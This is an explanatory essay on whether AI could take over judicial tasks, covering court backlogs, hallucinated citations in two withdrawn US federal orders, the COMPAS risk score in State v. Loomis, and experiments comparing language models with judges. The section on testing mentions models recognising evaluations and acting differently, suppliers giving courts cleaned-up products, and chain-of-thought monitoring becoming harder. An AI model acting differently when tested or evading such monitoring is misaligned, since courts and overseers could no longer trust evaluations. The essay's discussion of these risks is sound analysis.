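# Whether AI could be trusted to run a legal system, and which justice tasks should stay with humans

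## What judges do, and what is being asked about machines

Adjudication means deciding a dispute or a criminal charge by finding the facts, applying the law to them and ordering a result. Human judges, magistrates and juries have always done this work, with help from clerks. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, lawyers and governments have been asking how much of the work software could take over, and courts in several countries already use software for part of it.

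Most objections to an "AI judge" rest on two defects of current systems. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes cite cases that do not exist, and often nobody, including the developers, can see how a system reached its result. Engineers are working on both problems. If they succeed, would there still be a reason to keep human judges? The answer may well differ from one part of a judge's work to another, because a court does at least ten things. It sorts and schedules cases, researches the law, finds facts, judges whether witnesses are truthful, applies rules and standards, chooses a remedy or a sentence, gives reasons, hears appeals, develops the law, and checks the government.

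### A parking claim

Suppose a driver in England overstays in a private car park and ignores the charge. The operator sues her in the county court, where most civil disputes begin. Cases like hers are common. According to Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (2026), claimants lodged 571,250 claims between April and June 2026, more than in any quarter since the present series began in 2009. Money and damages claims made up 91% of the total, and about 245,000 claims were for less than £500. The Ministry of Justice thought private parking had probably driven the increase.

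If the driver never replies, the company can ask for a default judgment, an order to pay that the court issues without weighing any evidence. Default judgments made up 94% of the 368,000 judgments in that quarter. A proposal to automate "most civil judgments" is therefore fairly modest, since most of them involve hardly any adjudication.

If she does reply, somebody has to sort the case. A judge allocates a defended claim to one of four tracks, as the Ministry of Justice's *Civil courts* (2025) describes, and the small claims track takes the cheapest and simplest. Then the court has to find a date. Many parties settle or give up before it arrives: the Law Gazette counted 82,000 defended claims in the quarter and only 12,000 that went to trial. (These are not the same claims, since a trial comes months after a defence, but the proportion gives some idea.)

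At the hearing, the driver says that a tree hid the sign and that the payment machine was broken. The company produces a photograph of a clearly visible sign. To find the facts, the judge has to decide whether the driver is telling the truth. She can compare the story with the documents, look for contradictions and, less reliably, watch how the driver tells it. She may also need to research what earlier courts have held about signs in car parks.

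The judge then applies the law, which may be a rule or a standard. A rule fixes the result in advance, such as a charge for parking longer than two hours. A standard, such as a requirement that the company give drivers adequate notice of its terms, leaves the result to judgment in each case. The judge can apply the parking rule by checking how long the driver stayed, but applying the notice standard means deciding what a driver can fairly be expected to notice.

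If she overstayed because her son had an asthma attack, two judges could find the same facts, read the same precedents and still decide differently. A judge who practises formalism follows the letter of the rule, without regard to sympathy or the fairness of the result, and upholds the charge. A judge who practises equity departs from the rule or softens it, because applying it strictly would be unjust in this case. (English lawyers also use "equity" more narrowly, for the body of law that grew up in the old Court of Chancery.)

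Finally the judge chooses a remedy, either ordering payment or dismissing the claim, and gives reasons. The reasons show the loser why she lost and give a higher court something to check. Lawyers call this first decision of a case the first instance. In an appeal, a higher court reviews that decision. It seldom hears the witnesses again and mostly asks whether the first judge got the law wrong or ran the hearing unfairly.

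Courts that follow precedent develop the law through the disputes people happen to bring, so an appeal occasionally does more than correct a mistake. In *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), a man who had overstayed by 56 minutes fought an £85 parking charge up to the UK Supreme Court. He lost, but in deciding his case together with a much larger commercial one, the court rewrote the English law on when a contract may penalise a party for breaking it.

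### An assault charge

A man breaks another man's nose outside a pub, and the police charge him with assault. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Courts data* (2026), almost all criminal cases in England and Wales start in a magistrates' court, before three lay magistrates or a single district judge. The less serious cases end there. An assault of this kind is of middling seriousness, and may stay with the magistrates or go to the Crown Court.

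If the case goes to the Crown Court for trial, the judge rules on points of law and, after a conviction, chooses the sentence. The jury finds the facts and decides guilt. It must decide whether the friend who claims to have seen everything is truthful, and it must apply a standard by deciding whether the defendant, who pleads self-defence, used reasonable force. English juries give no reasons for a verdict, though the judge gives reasons for the sentence. A defendant convicted by magistrates can appeal to the Crown Court, and one convicted by a jury can seek permission to go to the Court of Appeal.

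Even scheduling trials is hard. Of 30,101 Crown Court trials in 2025, only 44% went ahead as planned. Another 31% "cracked", which usually means that the defendant pleaded guilty at the last moment or the prosecution dropped the case. The remaining 25% had to be rescheduled.

The tenth task, checking the government, is already a small part of the assault trial, since the state brings the charge and the court may throw it out. It is the whole purpose of judicial review, in which somebody asks a court to rule that a minister or public body has acted unlawfully. Legal Futures reported 1,328 such applications in April to June 2026, up 42% from a year earlier. Of these, 400 were about immigration and asylum. Sir Geoffrey Vos, who as Master of the Rolls heads civil justice in England and Wales, thinks this role sets courts apart from the rest of the state. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*,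 Vos (2026) told an audience of Scottish judges that a government may use AI to work out somebody's pension, but that a final judicial decision is that person's last chance to challenge the figure.

### Machine-made and machine-assisted decisions

Software can enter these tasks in two ways. In a machine-made decision, software sets a binding outcome and no person decides the case. In a machine-assisted decision, a human judge is responsible for the outcome, but software contributes research, a draft or a recommendation. Many proposals require a "human in the loop", a person who must review or approve the machine's output before it takes effect. How much that person decides can vary, since a judge can spend an hour or ten seconds considering a draft before approving it.

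Present use in the United States is almost entirely on the assisted side. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed American federal judges in December 2025. They sent a short questionnaire to a stratified random sample of 502 of the 1,738 bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeal judges, taking about 29% of each group. Only 112 replied (22.3%), which gives a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, before allowing for the possibility that judges with strong views on AI were more likely to answer. Six appeal judges replied, too few to support any conclusion about appeal courts.

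More than 60% of the respondents had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their work, but only 22.4% did so daily or weekly. They preferred products built into legal databases they already knew, with 38.4% having used Westlaw's AI research tools and 28.6% ChatGPT. When later asked what they used AI for, however, 51% ticked "I don't use AI in my work", including fifteen judges who had reported using one of the tools. Jaitley and colleagues suggest that these judges made an oversight or used AI so rarely that they did not count it. The safer reading is that most federal judges have tried such a tool and perhaps half regard it as part of their work.

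The judges used AI mostly for preparatory work. Legal research was the most common use, at 30.0%, followed by document review at 15.5%. Only 1.8% used AI to draft documents that go into a case file, such as orders and opinions. Another 4.5% used it to "inform decisions", and 1.8%, or two of the 110 judges, used it to "make decisions". The questionnaire did not define "make decisions", so we can't conclude that two federal judges let AI decide cases. Law clerks and other staff probably use the tools more, since 39.8% of judges reported that people in their chambers did legal research with AI, and some said they did not know what their staff did. The survey did not cover state judges, who far outnumber federal ones.

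### Why governments are tempted

Courts in many places cannot keep up with their caseloads. In England and Wales, the Crown Court received 120,693 cases in 2025 and completed 114,490. Between the end of 2019 and the end of June 2026, its open cases rose from 38,341 to 80,829, and those in the magistrates' courts rose from 223,577 to 380,230, according to the Ministry of Justice. The Law Society's *Mounting court backlogs continue to deny fair justice for all* (2026) reports that 21,002 Crown Court cases had been open for a year or more at the end of 2025. HeadTopics' *England Wales Court Backlog Hits Record High With Trials Delayed Past 2030*, citing figures the Press Association obtained, reports that 2,370 trials have start dates in 2029 and 555 have provisional dates in 2030. Among county court claims that reach trial, the median wait is 41 weeks for small claims and 55.9 weeks for larger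 ones.

Romania has a similar problem. Dima (2026), in *Dosarele din instanțe ar putea aștepta peste patru ani până la repartizare*, reported that pending cases there rose from 892,000 at the start of 2021 to about 1.46 million at the end of September 2026, while the number of serving judges fell from 4,590 at the end of 2021 to 4,319 at the end of 2025. The rise in pending cases overstates the growth in real disputes, because more than half of the extra work consists of short applications to enforce debts, which count as cases. Still, the average contested case in the lowest courts took 242 days in 2025, up from 195 in 2021. A Romanian think tank, the Sovereign Institute for Liberty & Justice, has proposed nineteen remedies, including using AI in drafting judgments.

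Machine decisions are attractive because each human decision takes hours of a trained person's time, while a program that has decided one parking claim can decide the next at very little cost. Vos expects "basic economics" to bring machines into routine judicial decisions, at first only where both parties agree. He cites a French legal think tank, Le Club des Juristes, which wants courts to consider algorithms for assessing personal injury compensation. He also warns that large caseloads may push states to adopt machine-made decisions without asking whether they suit the type of case.

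But a backlog does not by itself show that deciding cases is what causes the delay. Kirsty Brimelow, who chairs the Bar Council, the barristers' professional body, blames decades of cuts to criminal justice funding. An AI judge would do little for a trial that stalls because a barrister or witness is missing. The public also opposes some ways of reducing the backlog, even when humans would still make the decisions. The British government planned to relieve the Crown Court by having judges try some cases without a jury, but dropped the plan in autumn 2026. Alex Norris, the Justice Secretary, called judge-only trials complicated to implement and acknowledged the "strength of feeling" against the plans, according to Nation.Cymru's *Court backlogs will still fall despite jury trials U-turn, Alex Norris says*.

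### Supposing the defects repaired

The two familiar defects are hallucination and opacity. A hallucination is output that presents something false or non-existent, such as an invented precedent, as fact. One federal judge told Jaitley and colleagues about a trial memo in which ten of the eleven cases the software cited were fake. A system is opaque when the people affected by a decision, or even the developers, cannot find out why the system gave its result, as when a court relies on a risk score whose formula is a trade secret.

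The assumption of repair, made for argument's sake, is that an AI judge no longer fabricates and that the reasons it gives truthfully report how it decided. This assumes a great deal, because citing a real case but misstating what the court held is also hallucination, and Jaitley and colleagues note that such errors are harder to remove than fake cases. But an AI judge could meet this assumption without being wise or fair. It could, for example, disbelieve the driver because of her postcode and truthfully report that it did so. The assumption also leaves open who owns the machine, who may alter it, and whom the driver can hold to account if it goes wrong.

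There are three kinds of reasons for wanting a human judge. Technical reasons disappear when the system becomes good enough. For example, a judge must check a program's citations as long as the program sometimes invents them. Institutional reasons depend on who builds, controls and answers for the system, so better models alone cannot remove them. A woman suing the tax authority has reason to object if that authority can adjust the software that hears her claim. Reasons of principle would remain however good the system was and however well people governed it. Some people hold, for example, that only a fellow human being has the standing to condemn someone to prison. People disagree about whether any reason of principle is sound.

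It is often unclear which kind of ground someone is relying on. Vos gives five reasons why humans will stay important to justice: they should make the final appellate decisions about basic rights; they should develop legal principles as society changes; people need human help to understand and accept a machine's decisions; justice depends on public confidence as well as correct outcomes; and lawyers will have to explain a complicated world to their clients. He does not sort these reasons by kind, and some could fit more than one. The need for explanation looks technical, since a machine might come to explain things well. Confidence is harder to place. It might grow with experience of accurate machines, or it might depend on who runs them, and Vos observes that younger people are less hostile than his audience to machines deciding cases. As for final appeals, one person may want humans there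 because machines still make mistakes about rights, another because the government's supplier should not have the final say in cases against the government, and a third because other citizens should judge a citizen's basic rights. All three would reserve the same court for humans today, but only the first would have to change her mind if the machines stopped making mistakes.

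## Fabricated citations and a secret risk score: the two defects and what repairing them would take

### Two withdrawn orders

In July 2025, two American federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out false statements in them. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey had refused on June 30 to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against CorMedix, a drug company. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi had temporarily blocked, on July 20, a state law against diversity programmes in public schools and universities.

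*Federal Judge Withdraws Opinion* (2025), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes the letter that CorMedix's lawyers sent Neals on July 22. The opinion stated that courts had let three earlier cases continue when they had dismissed them, and it attributed quotations to decisions that do not contain them. Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, added that the opinion attributed to the defendants two statements nobody had accused them of making, including that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". In a lawsuit about whether a company misled its investors, an invented quotation of this kind is almost invented evidence. The opinion had been public for three weeks when the lawyers sent their letter, and according to The Washington Times (2025), one of them told Neals that people had already cited it as precedent in other cases.

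The Mississippi order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties to the case, misquoted the state law, and relied on sworn declarations from four people who appear nowhere in the case, as Grassley (2025) set out in a separate letter to Wingate. The legal information site FindLaw found that the order's exhibit numbers were real but the exhibits held other people's declarations. The state's lawyers raised the errors after two days, and Wingate replaced the order the next day. The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties"* (2025) reports that even the replacement cited a 1974 school case that does not appear to exist.

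Both judges answered Grassley's questions in October. Neals (2025) wrote that his intern, a law student, had used ChatGPT for research, against the rules of both his chambers and the law school. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from public documents in the case. Both chambers normally put drafts through several rounds of review, including a citation check, but in each case somebody had published an early draft that had skipped them. Neals has since put his ban on generative AI in writing; it had been a spoken rule. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft, and his staff attach a printout of each case it cites. He had earlier called the mistakes "clerical" and declined to explain them. He told the Senate he meant that his chambers had failed to confirm some information, and that the legal reasoning and the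 result were unaffected.

If the judges' accounts are right, a human was supposed to review the work but nobody did. In his Sydney lecture *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, Sir Geoffrey Vos (2026) called the usual argument from hallucination "entirely flawed", because anyone who lets false material go out under their name deserves the blame, whether it came from a trainee or a language model. This is a good answer for machine-assisted decisions, but nobody checks a machine-made order before it binds the parties, so the system has to get its sources right by itself.

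### Why a model invents a case

A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Legal citations are easy to imitate, since most consist of two names, a volume number, the abbreviation of a series of law reports and a page number. A model that doesn't look cases up writes a citation the way it writes any other text, so it can produce a convincing one whether or not the case exists.

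Training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when it has no suitable case to cite, but the usual way of grading models discourages this. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, draws on an argument by Adam Kalai and colleagues that models keep guessing because training and evaluation reward guesses. If a correct citation earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing, the same as "I don't know", the model should always guess, even with a 5% chance of being right. Now suppose a wrong citation loses *k* points. A model with probability *p* of being right should expect to gain *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points by guessing, which is more than zero only if *p* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). If a wrong citation loses five points, the model should guess only if it has at least an 83% chance of being right. Demir knows of no estimate of what *k* should be in legal research, and it presumably differs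 between a first draft and a final judgment.

The main remedy is retrieval, in which software searches a legal database and gives the model real passages to work from. This helps, but the search may find the wrong case, or the model may misread the right one. In tests published in 2024 and 2025, general chatbots hallucinated on at least 58% of legal queries, while specialised research tools with retrieval did so on 17% to 33%. The tested products have since changed.

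Current figures for the best-known legal tools are hard to find. Ho and Martin (2026) report in *An AI Playground for the Courts* that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have opted out of some efforts to compare products. The two Stanford researchers also report that a Westlaw AI tool invented 121 statutory provisions when asked to find every federal crime in the US Code. In August 2026 they asked it to compare several states' open-meetings laws, and for Pennsylvania it analysed a law about funding municipal pensions instead. These are individual failures, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate for ordinary use.

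Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested three smaller legal tools and ChatGPT on 200 questions about American law. An answer counted as accurate if it was correct in substance and contained no incorrect elements. Alexi, one of the vendors, reports that its tool scored 80% and the comparison group of lawyers scored 71%, so about one in five of the tool's answers had something wrong with it.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson report the newest figures on invented citations in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026). They gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight models, each of which had at some time been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They checked more than 8,000 citations, counting one as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name did not match the volume and page. The rate fell from around 25% for the GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, but rose again to 6.57% for GPT-5.1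 in late 2025, so newer models have not always hallucinated less. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to check. OpenAI has released several models since, and they may do better.

### Invented cases and misread ones

A computer can find most invented cases by looking up each citation in a database. Liu and colleagues tested how well language models perform this check and harder ones. They took excerpts from appeal briefs lawyers filed before 2022, planted errors in half of them, and gave several models search tools to find the errors. They also added real misstatements that language models had produced. All but the weakest model found more than 80% of the invented cases and mismatched names.

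Even this simple check depends on a complete database. The test included 132 genuine citations that were missing from lookup results in CourtListener, a free collection of American court opinions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) likewise attributes reported hallucination rates to the coverage of the database researchers use.

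A lookup does nothing to catch a real case misread. The three cases whose outcomes the CorMedix opinion reversed all existed, so somebody had to read them to notice that the courts had granted the motions to dismiss. This kind of error is common. Demir cites a public database of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, and in 933 of them somebody had cited a real authority for something it does not support. (The database shows what courts have noticed, and gives no idea of how many filings were free of errors.)

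Models can look for misreadings too, with mixed results. In Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-5 found 83.2% of the misstated holdings (what a court decided on a point of law). But across all types of error, only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained a planted mistake, so a clerk would spend much of her time on false alarms. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, in a different set-up, raised far fewer false alarms but missed more than a third of the errors. Real briefs would be harder to check than these excerpts, since one that Liu and colleagues collected had 193 pages and more than 1,000 citations.

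Demir's own experiment, from October 2026, tests whether a model will reject every case it is given when none fits. He used 5,314 passages from American judgments, each with the description of a cited case's holding removed, and asked models to choose the missing holding from a list. For 1,670 of the passages, he had replaced the correct holding in the list with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was "none of these". Of six ordinary language models, Gemini 3.8 Flash made the fewest errors on these passages, but it still chose a holding in 37.8% of them. Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 81.1%, and the older GPT-4o-mini in 85.6%. These were mostly small, cheap models on low reasoning settings. A court would presumably buy something better, but a government might choose models like these for half a million parking claims.

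Demir also tested "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of them, Jev, wrongly chose a holding in only 30.1% of the altered passages, but it also answered "none" in 26.2% of the passages where the correct holding was present. Combining two models worked better. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a decision model agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% of all passages to 9.4%, but the share of passages that needed human review even though the correct holding was present rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. A court could make such a system as cautious as it liked, but added caution would send more cases back to the human judges whose time it was meant to save.

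An AI judge would also have to resist being misled by the parties. Ho and Martin asked a model questions from a real appeal about TikTok, and in one they misdescribed an earlier ruling. The model accepted the description and reasoned from it. In most contested cases each side describes the precedents to suit itself, so a judge with this weakness would favour whichever side misdescribed them more boldly.

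Repairing hallucination therefore means preventing both invented citations and misread cases. Engineers can already prevent most invented citations by letting a system cite only what it has found in a reliable database. Preventing misreadings is further off. It requires a system that can identify what each court decided and detect when no case supports its conclusion. It is also harder to say when that repair would be complete, because competent lawyers disagree about what some cases decided. A reasonable test would be whether the system misreads cases less often than careful judges do.

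### Eric Loomis's risk score

Opacity can be a problem even when every fact in a decision is correct. Prosecutors in Wisconsin alleged that Eric Loomis drove the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis said he drove it only afterwards, and he pleaded to two lesser charges, driving a vehicle without its owner's consent and attempting to flee an officer. The report for his sentencing included results from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. COMPAS compares information from the person's criminal record and an interview with information about a similar group of people. It rated Loomis a high risk on all three of its scales, which cover offending before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. The judge cited that rating when sentencing him to six years in prison, according to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk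 of reoffending in limited circumstances*.

Loomis could see his scores and the answers that went into them, but not how much each answer counted, because the developer, Northpointe (now called equivant), kept the formula as a trade secret. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) notes that the creator of COMPAS had also said he did not design it for sentencing.

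The US Constitution forbids a state to take away anyone's liberty without due process of law, and American courts have held that this entitles defendants to be sentenced on accurate information. Loomis's lawyer, Rosenberg (2016), argued that nobody can challenge the scientific validity of a calculation they are not allowed to see, and objected that COMPAS took gender into account. Loomis also claimed that a score drawn from group data denied him an individualized sentence.

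In July 2016, all seven justices of the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis in *State v. Loomis*. They reasoned that he had been able to check the answers and the criminal record for mistakes, and that using gender made the predictions more accurate. They also accepted that the sentencing judge had independent reasons for the sentence, so the score had not determined it. But they barred later judges from using a COMPAS score to decide whether to imprison somebody or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community.

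The court also required any sentencing report that contains a COMPAS score to warn the judge in writing that the formula is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups and not individuals, and that nobody had yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population. The warnings also mention studies suggesting that COMPAS may rate too many minority offenders as high risk. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* reports that the justices had in mind, among others, an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica.

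Justice Abrahamson, concurring in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, wanted sentencing judges to explain on the record how they had reasoned about a score, including its strengths and weaknesses. She also complained that the justices did not properly understand COMPAS, and that lawyers on both sides had few answers when asked how it worked.

The warnings are of limited use, because a judge who reads that the formula is secret and possibly biased learns to be wary but cannot tell whether Loomis's score is too high, or by how much. equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* presents the other evidence supporting the sentence as the reason the score was not decisive. But if the score made no difference, the judge did not need it, and if it made some difference, part of Loomis's sentence rested on a calculation he could not contest. The court might reply that judges often hear evidence that supports a conclusion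 without deciding it, such as a second witness who confirms the first, but a defendant can cross-examine that witness.

### What a defendant would need to know

If Northpointe had published its code, Loomis could have found out how much each answer added to his score, and perhaps hired a statistician to challenge it. Disclosure gives a defendant most of what he needs when the formula is fairly simple, but almost nothing when the system is a language model, because nobody can work out the reason for a decision by reading the model's billions of numbers. Publishing them would let other experts test the system, but it wouldn't tell Loomis why he got his score.

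He would need an explanation of which facts and rules produced the result. The explanation must also be true, and a language model can write plausible reasons that have little to do with how it reached its answer. Suppose an AI judge rules against the driver in the parking case, and the stated reason is that the photograph contradicted her story. The court can partly check this explanation by running the case again with only her postcode changed. If she now wins, the explanation was false or left out something important. Nobody can test a human judge this way, because the judge would remember the first hearing.

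A true explanation of a decision may still fail to justify it. Justifying a decision means showing that the facts and the law support it, whatever caused the judge to reach it. If an AI judge's explanation correctly showed that it had relied on the driver's postcode, she would have a strong ground of appeal. Rosenberg's brief contains complaints about both explanation and justification. Publishing the formula would have answered his complaint about secrecy but not his complaint about gender, because everybody knew the program used gender and the dispute was about whether the law should allow it.

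Human judges mostly give justifications. A written judgment sets out the facts and law that support the result, and an appeal court asks whether they are sufficient, not whether they actually moved the judge, who may have disliked a witness's manner without realising it. Sometimes the judge has not written the first draft, as the Mississippi order shows. In the CorMedix case, Neals issued a new opinion in August 2025 that again refused to dismiss the lawsuit. That was not improper, since the remaining reasons may well have been enough, but a reader of the June opinion could not have known which of its reasons the result depended on.

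To assume repair is therefore to hold an AI judge to a higher standard than courts apply to human ones. There are some grounds for this, although Vos warns against "illogically holding AI to a different standard", and it seems unfair to demand more from a machine if human judges may give reasons that are only justifications. People have long experience of how human judges go wrong, and have developed procedures such as open hearings and rules against conflicts of interest in response. Human judges also differ from one another, so one judge's hidden prejudice affects only the cases she hears, whereas a hidden fault in a single program could affect every case in the country. An appeal to another copy of the program would not correct it. Some laws now give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but that right is of little use unless somebody can check that the explanation is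 true.

### Whether testing would be enough

Perhaps explanations matter less than results. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because it did work. A court could likewise test an AI judge on thousands of past cases, count its mistakes and compare them with those of human judges. If the machine did better, its opacity might seem a small price. (How well models do on whole cases is a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

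Tests of a language model are harder to rely on than drug trials, because a model can sometimes recognise that it is being evaluated and may then act differently from how it acts in ordinary use. It could apply the law evenly when tested on famous old cases and less evenly to a tenant's badly typed defence, even if its developers did not intend this.

A supplier could also cheat. Ho and Martin recall that Uber identified police and regulators who were using its app and showed them "phantom cars" that never arrived. They worry that an AI company might give judges a cleaned-up version of its product, and they want contracts that limit its ability to treat courts differently from other customers. Courts could also mix invented cases with real ones without telling the supplier, so that the tests would be hard for the company or the model to detect. This would help a good deal with ordinary small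 claims, which resemble one another, but it would be less reliable for rare and serious cases, because there are few real ones to hide the tests among.

Checking how a system reached its answer can reveal errors that the answer itself doesn't show. Ho and Martin asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to study the about 88,800 public comments on a repeal of federal environmental regulations and judge whether the agency had answered the main objections. In 18 minutes, the model produced a well-organised memorandum with citations. Ho and Martin had to go through the record of its searches to discover that it had retrieved only the top ten results for each one. A judge who read only the memorandum could not have told that anything was missing.

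The same idea lies behind efforts to monitor the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If the reasoning mentions the postcode, or that the case looks like a test, a human or another program can flag it. But this works only as long as the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing, which may not last. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the written reasoning of its newest model had become harder to monitor. Models may therefore become better at law while becoming harder to check, and a court that waited for greater accuracy before trusting a machine could have less evidence for that trust. For now, opacity is much further from being fixed than invented citations are.

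### Judged by other people's records

Suppose engineers complete the repair, and COMPAS is now public, validated in Wisconsin, free of racial bias and accurate about how it reaches each score. For Loomis, it reports that sixty of every hundred people with a history like his offended again (an invented figure). He could accept all of this and still object to spending longer in prison because of what sixty strangers did, since the other forty did not reoffend and he may be like them.

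The usual reply is that human judges generalise too. A judge who thinks that a man with four burglary convictions will probably commit another burglary is relying on what she has seen or heard of other burglars. She has never counted those cases, and her prediction may be less accurate than the program's. Others can at least check the program's generalisations.

Loomis might answer that a judge can also listen to him. She might learn that he has moved away from his old friends or is caring for a sick parent, and conclude that the usual pattern does not apply. This is a real advantage over COMPAS, which considers only the facts its designers chose, but a smaller one over a language model, which could read a letter from his employer or ask him questions. And when the judge decides that a man who cares for his mother is less likely to reoffend, she is still generalising, though about a smaller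 group, because every prediction about what a person will do relies on what that person or others have done before.

The reply shows that the objection also applies to human judges who lengthen a sentence because of what somebody might do, but it does not refute the objection. A person who thinks it wrong to punish Loomis for other people's records should oppose lengthening sentences based on predictions, whether the prediction comes from a program or from a judge's experience. The Wisconsin court forbade judges to use the COMPAS score to set the length of a sentence, but left them free to make the same prediction themselves. The objection is much weaker against a machine that decides whether Loomis was driving the car during the shooting, since that question concerns what he himself did.

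## Language models given the same cases as human judges

Real courts almost never give one case to thirty judges, so it is hard to tell how much of a decision comes from the law and how much from the judge. To find out, Holger Spamann, a Harvard law professor, twice recruited federal judges to decide identical cases. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago have since given nearly the same materials to language models, so the models' decisions can be compared with the judges'.

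### A war-crimes appeal

Spamann and Kloehn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, gave each judge 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at an international tribunal. The briefs were fictitious and dealt with one easily understood point of law. The four versions of the case differed in whether the materials presented the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agreed or conflicted with an earlier precedent.

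The judges responded to the defendant's character but not, detectably, to the precedent. A judge who simply followed the law would have considered the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, which was legally irrelevant. Law professors whom Spamann and Kloehn surveyed had expected the precedent to have the larger effect. With only about eight judges per version, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of the precedent.

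In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and compared its decisions with those of 31 of the judges (32 in the original paper). GPT-4o followed the precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was, as law students had in an earlier run of the experiment. Posner and Saran then tried several ways of prompting the model to act more like the judges, but none worked.

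They take the match with the students as a sign that GPT-4o is the worse judge. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner repeated the point in an April 2026 lecture, asking his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Most people would not, but mainly because students have never run a trial or questioned a witness. Their inexperience does not show that the professionals did better on the one point where the two groups differed. A student who ignores an irrelevant fact that sways a federal judge may have decided that case better. But Spamann and Kloehn describe the precedent as weak, so the judges had some reason to discount it, and the students and GPT-4o may have given it too much weight.

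### Kansas or Nebraska

The second case was more ordinary, a car accident with connections to more than one American state. In such cases, the court must first decide which state's law applies. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to choose between the laws of Kansas and Nebraska. The researchers told some judges that their court was in Wyoming, which has a rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. They told the others that their court was in South Dakota, which uses a standard, applying the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. They also varied the case's ties to each state and which side was more sympathetic.

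This time sympathy had no detectable effect on the judges. Klerman and Spamann also found at best weak evidence that the law influenced them, or that the rule constrained them more than the standard did.

Posner and Saran repeated this experiment with newer models in a follow-up paper, *Silicon Formalism*. The Czech trade magazine report Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* gives the share of legally correct answers for each model:

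| Who decided | Model released | Legally correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 92% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | – | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 50% |

Guessing between two possible answers would score about 50%, but judges could get the same score without guessing. In a 2021 version of their paper, Klerman and Spamann report that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap on damages. A judge who always awarded full compensation would be right whenever the law allowed it, which is about half the time in an evenly balanced experiment.

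According to a database summary of Klerman and Spamann's journal article, judges followed the law about 77% of the time in the Wyoming versions and less than half the time in the South Dakota versions. If the two groups were about equal in size, an overall rate of 52% would require a South Dakota rate of only about 27%, so Posner and Saran may be counting differently.

*Silicon Formalism* uses Klerman and Spamann's definition of an error as any departure from the law. Posner and Saran warn that such a departure need not be lawless, because a standard gives a judge discretion to reach a different result from the one a surface reading of the doctrine suggests. The 48% of answers that count as errors may therefore be of at least two kinds. Some judges in South Dakota may have weighed the connections to each state and reached an unusual result, while a judge in Wyoming who applied the wrong state's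 law either made a mistake or disregarded the rule.

GPT-5's perfect score also calls for caution. Klerman and Spamann's paper had been public for years when OpenAI released the model, so it may have been in GPT-5's training data. Federal judges also rarely settle such a question alone in 50 minutes, since a clerk would normally research it first. The low scores of GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout show that not every language model adheres strictly to the law. All the models in both experiments came out in 2024 or 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones, which may behave differently.

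### Following the law or doing justice

Neither experiment was designed to make the law produce an obviously unfair result, but Katz and Zamir (2026) studied that conflict directly in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*. In six experiments, they collected about 50,000 decisions on short case descriptions in which a legal rule conflicts with what would be fair in the particular situation. The participants were laypeople, legal professionals including judges, and three models: GPT-4o from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025.

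The humans balanced law and justice, but the models did not. When Katz and Zamir instructed the models to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasons. When instructed to decide by justice, they disregarded the legal rules. Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents changed little. They became somewhat less rigid when told to consider sympathy for the parties or asked to predict what a judge would do, but they stayed far more rigid than people.

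If these results carry over to the case of the parking driver whose son had an asthma attack, a model that the court tells to apply the contract will uphold the charge, and one that the court tells to be fair will excuse her with little regard for the contract. A human judge would be more likely to ask how serious the attack was, how long she overstayed and whether she could have moved the car. With a model, the result would depend less on the facts of her case than on a sentence in its instructions, and anyone allowed to edit that sentence could change the outcome of thousands of cases without changing the law. The assumption of repair does not remove this institutional problem.

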